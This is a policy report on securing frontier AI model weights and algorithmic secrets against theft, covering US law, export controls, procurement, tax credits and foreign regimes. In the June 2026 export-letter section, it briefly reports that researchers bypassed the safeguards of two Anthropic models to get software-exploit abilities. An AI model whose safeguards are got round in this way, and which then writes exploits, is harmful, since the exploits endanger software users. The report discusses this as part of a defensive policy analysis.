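The Manhattan Project, like today's AI companies, included foreign-born staff. Fermi, Szilard and Teller were immigrants, and a British delegation worked at Los Alamos. But those scientists moved to America and worked at sites the army controlled, while AI companies employ people in many countries, some of whom could find work at a rival lab at home. Excluding foreign staff would reduce the number of possible leaks, but it would also send away expertise that competitors would welcome.

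AI secrets can also be much shorter than nuclear ones. Zippe had to remember how to build a machine and then spend two years building it. A researcher may need only a minute to memorise a formula for setting the learning rate, and can use it the next day if the new employer has the chips.

The largest difference from nuclear secrets is that a weights file works as soon as someone copies it to suitable servers. Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the bomb, and the Soviet Union still needed industrial plants to make use of it. Someone who steals weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as the servers allow. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be stealing a working bomb that the thief could duplicate, and nothing in the nuclear record shows how to manage that. The use of a stolen model is also harder to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet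 test within days, but a government that runs a stolen model in its own data centre need not leave any trace abroad.

### Could the United States classify AI research?

The government can already classify AI research that it pays for or controls. It generally can't classify a private company's independent work, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act does cover private work, but only on nuclear matters. Mark and Scher conclude that extending classification to other private work would require a new law, since courts now expect agencies to have clear authority from Congress before they decide questions of major economic and political importance.

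A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Researchers communicate ideas to each other when they write about, discuss and teach algorithms. Weights are trillions of numbers that work as instructions to a machine, and nobody uses them to communicate ideas.

In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. A federal court agreed with him that the code was speech. An appeals court later took a similar view of source code, which people can read, but did not extend it to object code, which only machines use. These rulings don't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Courts might also apply a weaker test to restrictions on a company's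 code than to restrictions on a professor's paper.

An order forbidding publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article about the hydrogen bomb met that standard. The government could point to two cities already destroyed by atomic bombs, but Mark and Scher note that it has no comparable evidence about AI.

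A method that makes training 20 per cent cheaper would almost certainly fail this test. The harm would depend on who used the method, what they built with it and whether they would have found it anyway. The government would have a better case against a paper explaining how to get a model to design dangerous viruses. So the law would give the least protection to the general efficiency methods that matter most to the lead over China.

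Controls on releasing weights would be easier to defend. Even if a court treated a model as speech, it could allow a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, as long as the government had to justify each refusal. If the court decided the rules regulated what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses, the government would only need to show that the rules were closely related to an important interest. Mark and Scher think preventing catastrophic misuse would qualify. Licensing might still be too slow for companies that release models every few months.

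Contracts are a simpler legal way to restrict people who already know the secrets. Employees can sign confidentiality agreements, and a company that wants a government contract can accept classification as a condition. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had broken a promise to submit the manuscript for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Such agreements do not bind people who never signed them, such as Howard Morland or an independent researcher who rediscovers a lab's method.

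Prosecutors may hesitate to charge even a clearly illegal leak, because a public trial can confirm that the leaked information was true or force the government to reveal more. Agencies often fire the leaker or revoke their clearance instead. American secrecy law also does not bind a researcher in Beijing who finds the same method independently.

### The NSA and codebreaking research

In December 2026 a dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, raised many of these questions at once. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and the companies reported the weaknesses to the government. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, then asked the companies to pause such research, according to press reports.

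Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report citing two unnamed sources, says that Google had also paused. It adds that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look at important findings, and limits on what customers could do with the models. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. It also says that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

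*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed accounts of a pause, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it did not say whether it had asked for one. The agency's legal authority is unclear, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) points out, though the government may not need any if the companies agreed voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

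So far the arrangement looks more like the physicists' silence of 1940 than the *Progressive* case. A few organisations hold the findings and have reasons to cooperate with the government. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. But the companies warned that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

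The cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Foreign staff would be one difficulty for the agency, since a clearance rule could bar some cryptographers from reading their own work. A Reuters source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese labs kept working on the same problems throughout, the pause could have erased about two-thirds of the lead in this field.

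Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed, because defenders need to know what to repair. Cryptography differs from bomb design in that organisations can respond to a weakness by moving to newer encryption based on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, the old weaknesses will matter much less, though attackers may still be able to read messages they recorded earlier. Keeping a weakness secret for a year could therefore provide most of the protection needed. Developers have no similar way to make a stolen training method useless, so keeping the method secret for a year only delays a rival's use of it.

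## What do export, trade-secret and AI laws already cover?

The US government can't classify most private AI research without a new law, but existing laws restrict what AI companies and their employees can do with weights and methods. Export rules limit who may receive controlled items, and trade-secret law lets prosecutors and companies act after a theft. Neither sets a minimum standard of security, so a company can obey both and still protect its most valuable files poorly. California, New York and the European Union have begun to address this for weights, but not for methods.

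### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added model weights to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, under code 4E091. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control initially applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories had an exception, which let them store weights in most other countries if the data centre met certain security conditions. Officials would normally refuse licences for companies headquartered anywhere else. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

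The framework exempted open weights and did not restrict "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. A company that needed a licence to send a file to one customer in Brazil could therefore have posted the same file publicly online without one. The exemption protected open research, but it meant the rule could only stop transfers that a developer wanted to keep private.

The compute threshold could rise automatically. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence. Officials would have had to amend the rule to lower the threshold below 10²⁶.

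That was a weakness. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the control would not have applied to them even if they outperformed every open model. If training methods become three to six times as efficient each year, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had to cut the threshold by a factor of roughly 8 to 30 by December 2026 to keep covering models as capable as those it covered in January 2025.

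The security conditions were stricter than anything in current American law. A data centre storing controlled weights under the exception had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. It also had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, run an insider-threat programme and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

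The rule also allowed only a narrow set of commands on any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte file, this limit applied to any connection faster than about half a megabit a second, which is enough for roughly 1,000 simultaneous conversations. Nearly every commercial service would have had to limit its commands this way.

The conditions also came closer than any other American rule to protecting algorithmic secrets, because they required data centres to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high security rating as weights. But they applied to data centres abroad, so a company that kept its weights and methods in the United States exported nothing and did not have to meet them.

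On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), criticized the burden on companies and the treatment of friendly countries, but did not specifically object to protecting weights. The text remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which the Bureau confirmed that it had never enforced the framework.

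### The June 2026 letters

A year after disowning the control on weights, the Trump administration used export law to restrict access to finished models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

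Public reports linked the letter to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards, gaining access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

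A second letter on 26 June allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Both models returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the first letter.

The letter's legal basis was weak in several places. The department relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule against exports to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the second rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign person. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the Bureau's earlier opinions on remote access. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters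 doubted the Bureau already had it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A court could take months to rule, but Anthropic withdrew the models within days, so the letter had already achieved its purpose even if the government would have lost the case.

The letters limited access to the models but created no duty to secure them. Cutting off customers stopped outsiders from bypassing the models' safeguards to produce attack code. But anyone who stole the weights would have had the same abilities with no safeguards to bypass, and a thief would have ignored the licence requirement. To reduce the risk of theft, the department would have had to require measures such as encryption, limits on outgoing data or simulated attacks by outside testers.

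### Sharing knowledge with a colleague

American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague, even in conversation at an office in the United States, as an export to the colleague's country. This is known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose, but people on ordinary work visas do. The June letter's restriction on Anthropic's employees followed the same logic.

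The Diffusion Framework had avoided this problem by exempting permanent staff of American and allied companies. An American lab could have let a Chinese citizen on its staff work with controlled weights without a licence. The exemption kept foreign talent available but relied on each company's own vetting to protect against spies.

Deemed-export rules do not normally restrict the sharing of algorithmic secrets, because a licence is normally needed only for technology on the control list, and the list has no general entry for AI training methods. An engineer can usually explain a secret learning-rate formula to a Chinese colleague without a licence, but would need one to share some details of advanced chip design. In principle, the rules suit algorithmic secrets well, since export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and that definition fits a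 training recipe better than a finished model.

The Bureau could add training methods to the list, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would first require it to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would fail this test, and that agencies have mostly avoided them for that reason. A control on methods would also be hard to write, because describing a secret method precisely enough for companies to know what was covered would reveal part of it.

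Export rules also apply to some of a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests of models from four leading American developers. For at least one category of military equipment, each model produced information that an expert thought the rules on weapons technology would probably cover. The testers used plain questions and no tricks. They did not build anything from the answers, so the tests don't show that the information was accurate enough to use.

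The article argues that the company running the model is probably the exporter in such cases. Civil export penalties do not require proof of intent, so a company could be liable even if a user deceived its model. This risk gives AI companies an indirect reason to improve security. The article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use to log access, screen staff and restrict entry to buildings. A plan meant to keep missile designs from foreign employees would also help protect training methods stored on the same systems.

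### What the law can do after a theft

Trade-secret law protects methods as well as weights. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret for commercial gain can go to prison for up to 10 years. If the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, the maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court for damages and a court order to stop the use of the secret. In extraordinary cases, a judge can have copies seized before the suspect learns of the lawsuit.

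A weights file, a hyperparameter setting or a list of failed experiments can qualify as a trade secret. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The second condition is the closest American law comes to a general duty to protect methods. A company that lets thousands of employees read a method without restriction may later struggle to convince a court that it was a secret. But "reasonable" measures can be much weaker than those needed to stop a foreign intelligence service.

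The law also lets rivals discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained honestly. It is unsettled whether this protects a company that distils a model in breach of the model's terms of use. A federal court also cannot bar an engineer from a new job merely because of what the engineer knows.

Even a strong case may do little to preserve a technical lead. Prosecutors struggle to prove that a thief meant to help a foreign government, as the overturned espionage convictions in the Ding case show. American courts can't make a laboratory in Beijing delete what it has learned, and a stolen training method may be years out of date by the time a case reaches trial. The threat of prison probably deters employees who want to stay in the United States much more than it deters foreign intelligence officers.

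### Duties to secure weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from copying or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

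SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that promised only SL2 could comply by delivering SL2. Under the law, a developer has to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A foreign government could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft.

California's 10²⁶ threshold counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A single model above the threshold brings a company under the law, but the duties do not extend to its smaller models. As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

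European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to protect the model and the hardware it runs on adequately against cyberattack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that the EU's AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models under published legal powers. By contrast, the June 2026 American order on early government access to models relies on a classified threshold.

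A voluntary code of practice defines adequate protection. Companies that sign it agree to state which kinds of attacker their security should stop, keep a register of everywhere they store model weights, encrypt the weights, guard against insiders and have outsiders test the defences. They must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. A model is exempt from the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, and because, unlike a compute threshold, it does not go out of date as methods improve.

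None of these three regimes specifically requires companies to protect algorithmic secrets. Measures against intruders and corrupt employees will protect some methods incidentally, but a developer could satisfy the European code while its researchers discussed an unpublished architecture in an open chat channel. American defence procurement rules require contractors to protect sensitive government information, but not their own commercial research. The gap exists partly because these laws were written to prevent disasters caused by dangerous models, and a cheaper way to train a model is not dangerous in the same direct way.

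### China's plans

China may be moving towards stronger protection of its own AI. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) describes a Reuters report that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the country's leading models. The officials had also reportedly discussed using national security law to charge people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not report a decision on either measure.

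In 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which complicated American efforts to force a sale of TikTok. Chinese law therefore restricts a type of commercial algorithm by name, which American export law does not yet do for AI training methods.

Strict limits on leading models would conflict with the Chinese industry's practice of releasing weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, nine days after Zafar's article, and promised the full weights by the end of the month, so the discussions had not stopped open releases by then. If Beijing stopped open releases, American companies and researchers would lose access to the free models and methods that Chinese labs publish.

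### Who must do what

The table shows the main legal duties on AI companies as of 5 December 2026. Publicly traded companies in the United States must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which is the one duty they have that can extend to methods.

| Asset | Duty not to export | Duty to secure | Duty to report theft |
|---|---|---|---|
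| Weights | No standing American control on weights as such, but the Commerce Department can impose one on a company by letter | California: follow a published plan. New York: similar from January 2027. EU: adequate protection for models with systemic risk | EU code: within five days. California: only after death or injury. Listed American companies: if material |
| Methods | Usually none, because AI training methods are not on the American control list | None specific to AI; owners must take reasonable measures to keep trade-secret protection | Listed American companies: if material |
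| Outputs | Yes, if the answer contains controlled information such as weapons designs | None aimed at distillation | None aimed at distillation |

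## Could tax credits, procurement standards or public support pay for better security?

An AI company pays the full cost of its own security, but much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. If a foreign state steals a model that can break into software, the developer may lose some business while banks and hospitals face the attacks. Companies racing to build better models may also see security as an expensive delay, particularly if they think their competitors aren't paying for it, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025). A government can share the cost, make security a condition of its contracts, or require it by law.

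### When a company spends too little

Suppose a security programme would cost a company $200 million a year: $120 million for equipment and staff, and $80 million in profit lost because the programme slows research and product launches. It cuts the annual chance of a serious theft from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $600 million and everyone else $3 billion. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real figures.

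The programme saves the company an average of $90 million a year (0.15 × $600 million), so a company that counts only its own losses won't pay $200 million for it. But it saves the company and the public together $540 million (0.15 × $3.6 billion). If c is the cost of the programme, Δp the reduction in the chance of theft, L the company's loss and E everyone else's, the company spends too little when

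Δp × L < c < Δp × (L + E)

To change the company's decision, a policy has to make up the $110 million difference between the programme's cost and its value to the company. A company can't easily claim a tax credit for lost time, so a credit would have to cover 92 per cent of the $120 million spent on equipment and staff. A contract condition would work if losing the government's business would cost the company more than $110 million in profit, and a legal requirement would work if the expected penalty were larger than that. A $300 million fine with an even chance of detection would be enough, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not.

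A requirement that applies to every competitor can also make security cheaper. Some of the $80 million in lost profit comes from customers who switch to a faster rival, and they have less reason to switch if all the rivals slow down too. If switching accounts for $60 million of the loss, the gap shrinks to $50 million. Foreign competitors could still move faster, which is one of the main objections to strict American rules.

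Companies already have reasons to buy cheaper protection. If a programme with the same benefits cost $50 million, the company would pay for it anyway and a subsidy would achieve nothing. Companies also want to hide their methods from American rivals, even when sharing them would give customers better products. Public money should therefore go to the defences companies are least likely to buy, which are the expensive ones against foreign states.

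### Tax credits

Detailed proposals for a tax credit to protect model weights or algorithmic secrets are scarce. RAND's study doesn't include one among its four policy options, and the bills senators introduced in 2026 to counter AI theft rely on reporting, guidance and information sharing.

Governments have subsidised security through the tax system a few times. From 2008 to 2012, American companies that made or sold farm chemicals could claim a federal credit for 30 per cent of their security spending, up to $100,000 per site. Eligible spending included cameras, locks, background checks and computer security. In 2018 Maryland introduced a credit that refunded half of what small companies paid local suppliers for cybersecurity, up to $50,000. Both credits were tiny compared with the cost of protecting a data centre from a state intelligence agency.

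Two larger federal credits are useful models. The research credit rewards spending above a base amount, which reduces the subsidy for work a company would have done anyway. It may already cover some attempts to invent new security technology, but not guards or routine purchases. The credit for building chip factories covers 35 per cent of the investment, and a company that owes no tax can receive it as cash. An AI developer that isn't yet profitable would need a similar cash option.

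Deciding what spending qualifies for a security tax credit would be difficult. Encrypted hardware and shielded rooms are fairly clear cases, but a company needs new servers whether or not they are secure, so the credit should cover only the extra cost of the security features. An engineer might spend a third of her time on access controls and the rest on making training faster, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate the time spent on access controls. Tax inspectors can check invoices but can't easily tell whether a network would stop an intruder. A credit would therefore need a technical standard and independent assessors, as a contract condition or a legal requirement would.

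The credit could also cost the government far more than it adds to security spending. Suppose companies would spend $1 billion on eligible security without a credit, and a 30 per cent credit raises this to $1.2 billion. The government gives up $360 million in tax to get $200 million of extra spending. If the credit applies only to spending above $1 billion, the cost falls to $60 million, but officials have to guess what companies would have spent without it. That is especially hard when AI companies are growing quickly and their security budgets would rise anyway.

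Tax credits also work better for protecting weights than for protecting methods. Much of the protection for weights is hardware, which a company can buy and an inspector can count. Compartmentalizing methods mainly slows research, and a company has no invoice for lost research time on which to claim a credit.

### Section 1513 and defence contracts

Procurement is further along. The annual defence law for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers the model weights, source code and training data of any AI system the Pentagon acquires, and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". Its scope therefore includes algorithmic secrets, which is unusual in American law.

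The threats it lists include insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. Protection must match the harm that theft or tampering could do. For the most capable systems, contractors will need protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, which handle classified information and military operations.

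The Pentagon must first write a framework that sets out these protections. It must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for defence contracts, or take similar action to make contractors comply. As far as possible, the framework should extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect government information on their own networks.

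CMMC has three levels. The lowest has 15 basic requirements, which contractors check for themselves. The middle level has 110, and many contractors need an outside assessor to confirm compliance. The highest adds 24 more and a government assessment. Section 1513 would extend protection to the contractor's own product and the methods behind it.

The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. That could prevent wasteful rules, but it gives companies an argument against compartments and other measures that delay research.

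Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide, says Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a status update to Congress was due. Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary on the law, says the date had passed but doesn't report whether Congress received the update. A broader review of how the Pentagon secures its AI was due by 31 August, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. By early December there was no public sign of a finished framework or a proposed contract rule.

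Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, another legal guide, estimates that the regulations needed to apply such provisions can take two to four years or longer. CMMC grew out of the fiscal 2020 defence law and took effect only in late 2025. If the AI rules take as long as CMMC did, they will reach contracts around the end of 2031. By then, any training method that was secret in 2025 will probably be obsolete.

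### What Congress might add

Two Senate bills would require contractors to start reporting thefts long before the Pentagon finishes a security standard. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would put a reporting clause in the contracts of companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Companies would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or a foreign adversary's attempt to get their intellectual property, including through an employee, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. The clause would apply to new contracts 30 days after the bill became law, and the Pentagon would have to add it to existing ones within 90 days.

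In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks proposed a second bill, which would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report stolen weights within 72 hours. The security guidance in the bill would be voluntary.

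Reporting would close part of the gap in California's law, under which a company can keep a theft secret unless it causes death or injury. It would also let officials warn other companies about an attacker's techniques. But a company can report only the thefts it notices, and a file listing everyone with access to the weights at each major lab would be valuable to spies.

A May subcommittee draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included a programme for recording AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. It also included a framework for putting new models into use quickly, which could add to the pressure to accept weak security. A proposed House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, called for voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats.

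The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. The bill includes a trial of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. The trial may improve the Pentagon's own security, but it doesn't set a standard for the labs that build the models.

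### Can the Pentagon's buying power change the labs?

Supporters of Section 1513 hope its effects will spread beyond defence. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, argues that procurement rules give suppliers a market incentive to build security into their products. Crowell & Moring think the Pentagon buys enough for its requirements to become standard across the market. This is plausible where running one secure system for all customers is cheaper than running a separate one for the Pentagon. The law also covers companies that store or host AI for the Pentagon, including cloud providers that serve many commercial customers.

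But the money is small for a leading lab. Vincent reports that in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. If a company earned the full amount in one year at a 20 per cent profit margin, it would make $40 million. In the earlier example, the company would need $110 million to justify the security programme, so it would be better off without the contract. The Pentagon could pay more for a securely developed model, and unlike a tax credit, the higher price could also compensate for slower research.

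A company can also lose the government's business for reasons unrelated to security. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over military uses of its technology. A standard that applies only to Pentagon suppliers may therefore fail to cover one of the labs that thieves have the most reason to target.

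Another weakness is that Section 1513 covers systems only after the Pentagon has acquired them, so it doesn't directly protect a model still in training or a new method that no purchased model uses. These may be a lab's most valuable secrets. A company that improves its whole network to meet the standard would protect them anyway, but one that builds a separate system for government work might not.

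Finally, the buyer may not enforce its own rules. Mitch and colleagues describe how some federal agencies used unapproved cloud services because FedRAMP approval was delayed. Military officials who want the newest model quickly could press for similar exceptions.

### Lessons from seven other sets of rules

Other industries have also underinvested in security. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American compliance regimes for chemical plants, nuclear power stations, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, and the classified and unclassified information that defence contractors hold. They also drew on FedRAMP and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

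Nuclear power has the strongest enforcement because a company can't run a reactor without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects plants, monitors those with repeated problems more closely, and can suspend or revoke their licences. By contrast, a defence contractor that dislikes the rules for classified work can stop doing that work.

The chemical rules set 18 security goals and let each high-risk site propose its own way of meeting them, which officials then reviewed. A university that kept dangerous chemicals in one building, for example, could control access to that building instead of fencing the whole campus. The rules also show that a well-designed program can weaken over time. The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for the sites, and its power to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

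The electricity industry first tried voluntary standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards mandatory and allowed penalties. This is fairly good evidence against relying on voluntary promises from AI labs, although a blackout is much more visible to the public than a stolen file.

Letting companies assess themselves has worked badly. When health officials began auditing organisations that held medical records, they found many without basic safeguards. In 2019, Pentagon auditors found that contractors who had vouched for their own compliance lacked protections as simple as multifactor login. Those findings helped persuade the Pentagon to require outside assessments for many contractors under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme.

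An inspection agency also needs enough staff. The health department's privacy office covers more than a million organisations, but at one point had only 60 investigators. AI companies should be easier to inspect, since only a few train frontier models and an agency could visit each several times a year. Hiring inspectors who understand those systems may be harder, because AI labs compete for the same people.

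The comparison can't establish which kind of rule prevents the most theft, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security failures and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI labs. The evidence for outside checks is stronger, because audits in two very different fields found the same gap between what organisations reported and what they did.

RAND offers four approaches for AI:

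- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect them, attack their systems as a test and suspend operations if necessary.
- The government could buy AI only from developers that pass a security assessment, under an extension of FedRAMP.
- AI companies could form a group that sets standards and certifies its members.
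- Companies could keep regulating themselves, with voluntary help from the government.

RAND rates the first option highest for security and compliance but also expects it to burden companies most. It rates the second medium for security, compliance and burden, and the fourth lowest for security. It doesn't recommend a single option for every situation, but says government-led rules may be justified if officials think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.

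Under the first option, the agency would use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, so it would have to keep lowering the threshold, as with other compute limits. RAND also leaves the detailed protections for later, so a regulator would still have to decide whether they should cover methods as well as weights.

### Help that companies can't buy

A rich company can buy encrypted servers and hire skilled testers, but it can't buy a classified warning that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of its engineers, or hire a team with the NSA's experience and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. Private background checks also can't include a search of the government's intelligence files.

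The fiscal 2026 defence law begins to provide some of this help. *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a review by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says the law requires the head of the NSA to identify weaknesses that could let foreign states steal or sabotage advanced AI. A Senate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the agency turn such knowledge into a playbook. FedScoop reports that the playbook would include ways to protect weights and would identify parts of the AI supply chain that could help an adversary build its own models. Those parts could include methods.

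Companies may also hesitate to warn one another about threats, since agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. A bill announced in July 2026 by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) would protect AI companies that share information about threats and coordinate their defences in good faith. It would keep the bans on price-fixing and other anticompetitive conduct. Companies could then face less legal risk when comparing records of suspected distillation, which secure data centres and tax credits would not stop.

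Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine how well companies protect model weights. The bill would also create government and industry centres for testing AI security. An independent audit of the leading labs would help officials decide where public money is needed, but an audit limited to weights could miss the chat channels and notes where methods leak.

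Test attacks are probably the most useful of these services because they show whether defences work, which paperwork can't. They could test the protection of algorithmic secrets as well as weights if the team also tried to recruit staff, listen in on meetings and search shared documents. Nevo's proposal for quarterly attacks by intelligence agencies would go furthest, though a company would have to trust those agencies with knowledge of its weaknesses.

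Clearances would let companies receive classified warnings and give them better-vetted staff. But they would also exclude many foreign researchers, and the government's background-check files aren't always safe. In 2015, officials revealed that hackers had stolen such records on 21.5 million people, which could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to blackmail or recruit.

The most ambitious form of help is a secure site, such as the government-owned data centres that Nevo wants. A House amendment proposed in June 2026 would go further by calling for an assessment of a single, highly secure Pentagon project to develop advanced AI, along with plans to protect both weights and the "core insights" needed to build such systems (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One site would be easier to guard than many, but it would also put the best secrets in one place and could end the competition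 that helped produce them.

Free help alone wouldn't change the decision in the earlier example. If government testing and vetting replaced $40 million of the company's spending, the programme would still cost $70 million more than it was worth to the company.

### Comparing the tools

The table gives rough judgements, since most of these policies don't yet exist for AI.

| Tool | Who pays | How soon it could work | Whom it reaches | Does it protect methods? |
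|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Taxpayers, including for some spending that would have happened anyway | A year or two after Congress agrees on eligible spending | Companies that choose to claim it | Partly; it pays for equipment and staff but not lost research time |
| Contract standard | Suppliers at first, then the government through higher prices | Two to six years under the usual process | Government suppliers and their hosts | Yes under Section 1513, for systems the Pentagon buys |
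| Legal requirement | Mostly companies | Several years, including time to hire inspectors | Every developer the law covers | Only if the law names them |
| Government intelligence and test attacks | Taxpayers | Months for a few labs, if they cooperate | Labs that accept help | Yes, if tests include staff and documents |
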